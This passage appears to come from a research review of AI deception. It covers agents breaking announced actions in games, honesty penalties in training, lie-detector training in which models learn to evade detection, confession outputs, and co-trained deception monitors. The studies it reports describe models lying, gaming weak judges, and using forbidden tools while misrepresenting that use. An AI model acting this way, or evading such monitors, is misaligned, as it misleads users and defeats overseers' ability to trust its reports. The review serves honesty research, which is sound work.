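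Without permission to lie, 44% of declarations did not match the next action. When the instructions said that lying was allowed, the figure rose to 65%. Bhandary and colleagues divide the mismatches into three types:

| Type | Declared | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | An attack | Attacked nobody |
| Diversion | An attack on one player | Attacked another |
| Backstab | No attack | Attacked |

Permission doubled diversions, from 17% to 34% of declarations, while bluffs rose from about a quarter to about 30%. Backstabs, the only one of the three that breaks a promise of peace, stayed between roughly 0.4% and 2%. These figures are shares of all declarations, so if few agents promised peace, the proportion of those promises that they broke could be much higher.

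In some runs, agents also saw a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. This memory left the overall rate of false declarations about the same but reduced backstabbing. The share of the environment left at the end rose from 40% to 54% without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% with it. The proportion of runs ending in extinction fell from 13% to zero, although the number of attacks barely changed. This may be because agents learned which declarations to ignore. The game did not require anyone to punish a liar, so this tested reputation more than sanctions.

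As with broken promises in Diplomacy, some of these mismatches may be changes of plan rather than lies. Bhandary and colleagues recorded declarations and actions but not private plans, so they cannot tell the two apart.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents write a private plan in each round, then make public announcements in turn, and finally choose their actions. If an agent planned one action, announced another and then broke the announcement, the researchers counted the break as premeditated. They ran six games of ten rounds with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

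How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. Claude's rate was 0% in one game and 62% in another, and Llama's ranged from 10% to 99%. (The paper gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for a single model, but those figures belong to two different models.) In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaks were premeditated. But in a game where one player has to volunteer for the good of the group, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated, so most looked more like changes of mind. The private plans are text that a model generated, and may not reflect how it chose its action.

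A high rate of broken announcements is not always harmful, as one of the games, Diner's Dilemma, shows. Five players split a restaurant bill, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all do better if everybody orders a cheap one. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, breaking 98% of their announcements but earning more than groups in which everyone ordered expensive meals. However, a single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The Llama agent's behaviour was consistent with trusting their announcements, and the earnings gap lasted all ten rounds.

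Memory did not correct this, although agents rated each other's trustworthiness after every round. Punishment is also difficult in this game because a player can retaliate only by ordering an expensive meal, which raises everyone's bill. A Sanctioning Agent in Diplomacy, by contrast, can choose moves that hurt one particular opponent.

### Honest while it pays

Mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents in the same game did become more honest. In the first round, they nearly always announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth, they truthfully announced the expensive meals, and their trust in each other rose. But they still ordered the same meals and earned the same amount. A false announcement no longer gained them anything, because everyone ordered expensive meals regardless of what the others announced.

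The Learned Deviator's honesty is conditional in the same way. It uses the same networks as the Conditional Deviator, which breaks agreements for any gain, and differs from it only in two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose those thresholds for their win rate against players that retaliate. If they had tuned them against Baseline Negotiators, which never retaliate, the best setting would almost certainly have been far less honest. A disposition to be honest would have to persist even against opponents that don't retaliate.

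The Baseline Negotiators come closer to having an honest disposition, because they are programmed to keep contracts whatever they could gain by breaking them, and the deviators exploited this. Sanctioning Agents also keep their own contracts unconditionally, but they punish agents that break theirs. Both kinds of agent are honest by design, and the sanctions only reduce the disadvantage of being honest.

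For a designer, the difference matters most when sanctions are weakest. An agent that keeps 99.8% of its agreements may break the remaining 0.2% when it has the most to gain and its partner can do least about it. Language models may be open to the same pressure. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found that fine-tuning bargaining agents on financial gain made them better at getting good deals but also more dishonest.

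A direct test would be to train an agent among players that punish broken promises, then move it to games where nobody can retaliate and count the promises it keeps. The agent should play some of these games without further training, to see whether honesty has become a habit, and others after further training has let it adapt.

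## Honesty penalties during training: signalling agents and language models

Sanctions in Diplomacy depend on other players who are able and willing to retaliate. A designer who controls an agent's training can instead penalise lies through the agent's reward, including lies that no other player would punish. In several experiments, the choice of what to penalise mattered as much as the size of the penalty.

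### A professor's letters

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) used a penalty of this kind to train agents that send signals in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The sender knows something the receiver does not, but it can only send messages. The receiver's actions determine both agents' rewards.

Their main example is a standard one from economics. A professor writes letters for students, of whom one third are strong and two thirds weak. A company sees only the letters. It earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor earns 1 for every hire. Suppose the professor recommends every strong student and a share x of the weak ones. If the company hires everyone the professor recommends, the average rewards per student are 1/3 + 2x/3 for the professor and 1/3 − 2x/3 for the company:

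| Share of weak students recommended | Professor | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a recommended student is more likely to be weak than strong, so the company stops hiring.

The obedience constraint requires that the receiver do at least as well by following a signal as by doing anything else:

Σ_s P(s) φ(a|s) [w(s,a) − w(s,a′)] ≥ 0

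P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a|s) is the probability that the sender recommends action a in that state, and w is the receiver's reward. For a recommendation to hire, the left side is (1 − 2x)/3, so x can be at most 1/2. The constraint therefore limits lying but still allows some. The professor does best when x = 1/2, where half of the recommended students are weak and the company gains nothing from the letters.

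For agents that learn, Lin and colleagues replace recommendations with general messages. They compare what the receiver gains from its response to a message σ with what it would gain from its response to another message σ′, and call the difference C(σ,σ′). The sender then maximises

V + Σ λ min(0, C(σ,σ′))

where V is its expected return and λ is a multiplier that the researchers fix in advance. A message that satisfies the constraint costs nothing, and a violation costs λ times the shortfall. If the company kept trusting every letter, λ would have to be above 1 to stop the professor from exceeding the limit, much as a poker penalty had to exceed the pot.

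After training without the constraint, the letters carried no information and the company hired nobody. Training with the constraint reached the best outcome for the professor, in which the letters were worth believing but still recommended about half of the weak students. An older method called DIAL, which trains the sender on feedback from the receiver, produced honest letters.

One way to get more honesty is to require that the receiver gain by some margin. Lin and colleagues suggest this because a company that thinks ahead might refuse to hire anyone until the letters improved. In a simple version, the company must gain at least m per student from following the letters. Then x can be at most (1 − 3m)/2, and the professor's best reward is 2/3 − m. Raising m lowers that reward by the same amount until m reaches 1/3, where the letters are fully honest and the professor earns half as much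 as with no margin.

In the experiments, the margin ε applied to the total of C over all pairs of messages, so it is not on the same scale as m. Lin and colleagues measured honesty as the gap between how often the professor sends a given signal about strong students and about weak ones. This gap is 1 for honest letters, 1/2 at the professor's best outcome and 0 for letters that carry no information. It rose with both ε and λ, then levelled off once λ passed 3.75 or ε passed 0.15. They calculated by hand how much reward the professor loses by being fully honest, but did not report how its reward changed as they raised ε and λ.

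### Penalising the listener's false beliefs

The professor has only two signals. In a conversation, a speaker can mislead with a true remark or by leaving something out, so Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure what the listener ends up believing. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

M = (1/n) × (‖f − b_n‖ − ‖f − b₀‖)

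Here f is a list of facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs about them are b₀ before the conversation and b_n after the speaker has spoken n times. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the beliefs and the facts. A language model estimates the beliefs from the conversation.

Suppose a seller knows that a house is small, has no garage and is on a quiet street. A buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of "large", "garage" and "quiet", so the gaps between belief and truth sum to 1.5. After two remarks by the seller, the beliefs are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The gaps now sum to 2.2, so M is (2.2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.35. If the seller had instead left the buyer with beliefs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, M would be −0.6.

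An agent penalised for M therefore gains by informing the listener and gains nothing by staying silent. The belief bonus in Rescue the General tracked only a player's role, whereas M covers every fact on the designer's list and no others. M also treats an honest mistake like a lie.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in four tasks: persuading a buyer to view a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over items. The models deceived in about 26% of turns without being told to. Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with M, 0.74 with a measure of how far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction, and 0.61 with a count of false statements. The first two correlations are too close to separate reliably with 60 dialogues.

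Only the house task was used for training. These are some of the results, with M rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Its instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
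| KTO, both goals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, belief measure only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO and PPO are training algorithms. The last row is the paper's headline result, a 77.6% reduction in misalignment from the instruction-tuned model's 0.49. Abdulhai and colleagues say this came without a significant sacrifice in task performance, but that understates the loss, since task reward fell by about a quarter. Something in the training other than the honesty penalty may have caused the drop, because KTO also ended at a task reward of 0.40 when it trained on task reward alone. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues looks like a better trade-off than either algorithm, because it halved misalignment with almost no loss in task performance.

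The percentage also depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the rescaling is linear over the full range of M, a score of 0.5 means that the listener's beliefs got no better or worse overall. The instruction-tuned seller would then have been unhelpful on average rather than misleading, and the trained seller would have been informative. That would still be an improvement, but "77.6% less deception" would describe it poorly.

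The buyer was a trusting language model that, like the frozen caller in poker, did not learn. The seller was also scored at the end with the same measure used to train it. An independent test with people would have shown whether real buyers would be better informed too.

### Training with a lie detector

Measuring belief misalignment requires a list of the true facts for every conversation. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less laborious approach, in which a lie detector flags suspicious answers and careful reviewers check only those. They asked whether a model trained this way becomes honest or just learns to evade the detector.

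They built a dataset of about 65,000 situations, each with one true and one false answer. In one, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it. The detector is a probe on the model's activations, like those in the Among Us studies, and trained on 5% of the examples. The rest received preference labels based on these rewards:

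| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

A formula turned the rewards into simulated choices, so that the labeller preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. (The paper says that a detected lie won 5% of the time, but these rewards give 12%.)

If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, compared with 1 for the truth, so the truth should earn more whenever p is above 1/3. In the experiment, one training algorithm produced mostly lies even when the detector caught well over half of them. The calculation assumes every lie is equally likely to be caught, but a model may learn to avoid detection.

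Three settings decided the outcome. The first was the detector's accuracy, and the second was the training algorithm. GRPO compares the model's own answers to each prompt, as the training of the Avalon detector did. With DPO, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers and never tries out its own. On a sample of 100 prompts, the trained models did as follows:

| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | False answers after training |
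|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

GRPO's results changed abruptly when the detector caught about 70% to 75% of lies. DPO's deception rate rose much more gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed under 25% for realistic detectors.

The third setting was the strength β of a penalty that holds the model π close to a reference model π₀:

J = R − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

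KL is the same measure of distance between policies used in Rescue the General. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a β below 0.05 gave roughly 90% undetected lies, and a larger β pushed deception towards zero. When the detector caught about 90%, β mattered much less. The models had been trained to be honest before the experiment, so staying close to the reference kept them fairly honest.

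Raising the detection rate from about 68% to 91% of lies also raised the rate of false alarms, from one true answer in 1,000 to one in 100. That seems a good trade for most purposes. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, strong regularisation towards an honest reference model, algorithms that explore less, and a separate monitor that is not used in training.

The dataset grades answers only for truth, so the study can't show how much honesty reduced usefulness. It also counts an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts the stated facts, so the vague talk that dominated Milkowski and Weninger's Among Us games would mostly pass as honest. Larger models could end up more or less deceptive, because detectors get more accurate with model size but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed.

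### A separate reward for admitting it

Another option is to leave the answer's reward unchanged and train the model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, called a confession, which the model writes after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer.

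This reward decomposition is unusual because the designer never adds the two rewards together. One trains the model's answer and the other trains its confession, so a model that cheats in its answer can still earn the full confession reward by admitting that it cheated.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" although the counts are wrong, then reports in its confession that it did not meet the requirement.

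OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke cheating, disobeying instructions and similar failures. On average, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

A further test used a weak judge for both rewards. The model learned to exploit this judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI explains this by arguing that telling the truth with evidence is easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will accept. That is plausible for current models and simple failures, but less convincing when the model only has to claim in its confession that nothing went wrong, because checking that claim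 can be as hard as checking the original answer.

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misconduct but do not prevent it. The experiment was also small, and most of the missed cases occurred because the model had misunderstood its instructions or not noticed its mistake. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows up with a preliminary comparison between confessions and monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Confessions worked even for answers written without such reasoning, which is useful if later models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

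### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to both earlier kinds of penalty because belief measures need facts specified in advance and a fixed monitor can't respond when the agent changes its behaviour. They instead train the monitor as a second player.

The agent does a task, and an evaluator who sees only part of what happened gives it a reward R. The monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. An accusation has to name the behaviour, quote evidence and explain the connection. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed. It checks that the quotations really appear in the record and that they support the charge, then gives the monitor a score V. A sound accusation earns a positive score, a correct report of no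 deception earns zero, and a false or unsupported claim earns a negative score. The agent's reward is

R − λ max(0, V)

so it pays for verified deception and gains nothing from a false accusation.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium of this game is honest if the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains by deceiving the evaluator. For rewards between 0 and 1, they say any λ above 1 is enough, but this holds only if the monitor catches every case. If it misses some, the penalty needs to be larger, as with undetected bluffs in poker.

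A second theorem allows the verifier to make mistakes, provided that its expected error stays below a limit on every possible input. The three verifiers in the experiments had average error rates below that limit, but their error could still exceed it on some inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained agents are honest, and the evidence for their honesty comes from the tests.

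The researchers used three tasks. In role-playing, the agent is a professional with a hidden bad motive or a mistake to conceal, and a user questions it. In SearchQA it answers factual questions, and in WebShop it buys products, with forbidden tools available in both that make the task easier. Training started from agents that had already learned to exploit these opportunities. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, were:

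| Training | Deceptive in role-play | SearchQA success within the rules | WebShop success within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With general safety training | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Agent monitors itself | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor, full accusations | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
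| Monitor also learns | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the monitor trains, so the monitor's learning made a large difference in role-play. In WebShop, it added 5 points for this model. The paper's average gain of 39.8 points there comes mostly from the two smaller models, which gained 50 and 64. A monitor with only 3 billion parameters worked about as well on Qwen3-8B, with 5.6% deception in role-play.

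Some of the behaviour in these results breaks a rule without creating a false belief, so it isn't deception. When Qwen3-8B trained on task reward alone, it used SearchQA's forbidden tool almost every time, but it misrepresented the result as an ordinary web search only 5.2% of the time. The role-play figures are closer to measuring deception in the sense used for Red's alibi, although they rely on another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose judgements matched people's on 93.3% of 480 samples.

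### From assistants to opponents

Only Lin and colleagues tested a penalty in games where two learning players had different goals, and even in those games both could gain from some honesty. In a zero-sum game, any message that helps the receiver hurts the sender. Under the obedience constraint, the sender could then do no better than stay silent, and a required margin would force it to give away part of its position.

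The language-model results come from easier settings. Abdulhai and colleagues included a bargaining game in their measurements but trained only the house seller. Li and colleagues' monitor opposes the agent, but the agent has no competitor when it answers questions or shops for products, and it could do both well without cheating. But an Impostor who answers every question truthfully will usually lose, so a penalty would have to outweigh most of the value of winning to deter lying.

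Cundy and Gleave's advice to keep a model close to an honest reference model may not carry over to game-playing agents either. A chat model provides such a reference, but an agent that learned Stratego or Werewolf through self-play already bluffs, and keeping it close to that policy would preserve the bluffs. Path-specific objectives don't require an honest model to imitate, but they can remove the reward for useful messages as well as deceptive ones.

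Games make one part of the job easier, because their logs already contain the facts needed to measure belief misalignment. Confessions might also suit games, because they don't require the agent to play differently. Red could tell the crew it was in Storage, win the vote, and afterwards report to the designer that the alibi was false. However, OpenAI's tests did not include a game of this kind, and a model that has just won by lying may be less likely to confess than one that has miscounted the words in a sentence.
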